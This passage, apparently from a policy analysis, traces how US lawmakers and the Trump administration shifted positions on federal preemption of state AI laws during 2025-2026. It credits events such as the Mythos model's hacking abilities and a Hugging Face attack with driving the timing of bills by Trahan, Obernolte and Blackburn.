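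They will start again in a different Congress. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Democratic leaders will set the agenda, but most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Trump can also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. He still opposed AI regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

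### What drove the changes

The framings did not determine these choices. The administration started with a business-led view, but within about six months it went from fighting state safety laws to taking a model off the market. The arguments about markets and externalities had not changed in that time, but Anthropic had built a model with new hacking abilities. Trahan also said Mythos persuaded her to support the June draft.

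The Hugging Face attack had a similar effect in the House. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans urged House leaders to respond to recent "warning shots" before a catastrophe, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The ten included Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium a year earlier.

Events explain the timing of politicians' proposals better than their content. Blackburn offered to combine preemption with new protections in December 2025, four months before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard of Mythos. The terms of preemption also closely followed the bargaining. Its supporters first sought a ten-year ban on most state AI laws. When the Senate rejected that, the June draft proposed three years of preemption and covered only development. Critics attacked the draft, and the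 July bill covered only rules on catastrophic risk. After Democrats won both chambers, Trahan's version allowed stricter state laws.

Trahan's own views could also explain the last step. She had favoured strong oversight of AI before she began working with Obernolte, so the November version may be closer to what she wanted all along, and the election may have made it possible to ask for it. She may also have been responding to safety groups, which had objected to a ceiling months earlier. Records of who requested each change would help separate these explanations. The timing alone can't, because the election and the objections would both have encouraged the same changes.

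The framings had a narrower influence on what each side was willing to trade. Obernolte accepted audits, verifiers and emergency orders but insisted on uniform national rules. Trahan accepted limits on the states in return for federal duties stronger than the states' own. Trump kept to his framing despite contrary events. He allowed his administration to act against one model on security grounds, but he still opposed general regulation five months after Mythos and two months after the Hugging Face attack.

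The next Congress will be a better test. To enact a federal floor, Democrats will need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes in both chambers to override his veto. If they offer a ceiling to win that support, the need to compromise will have outweighed any preference for letting states go further.
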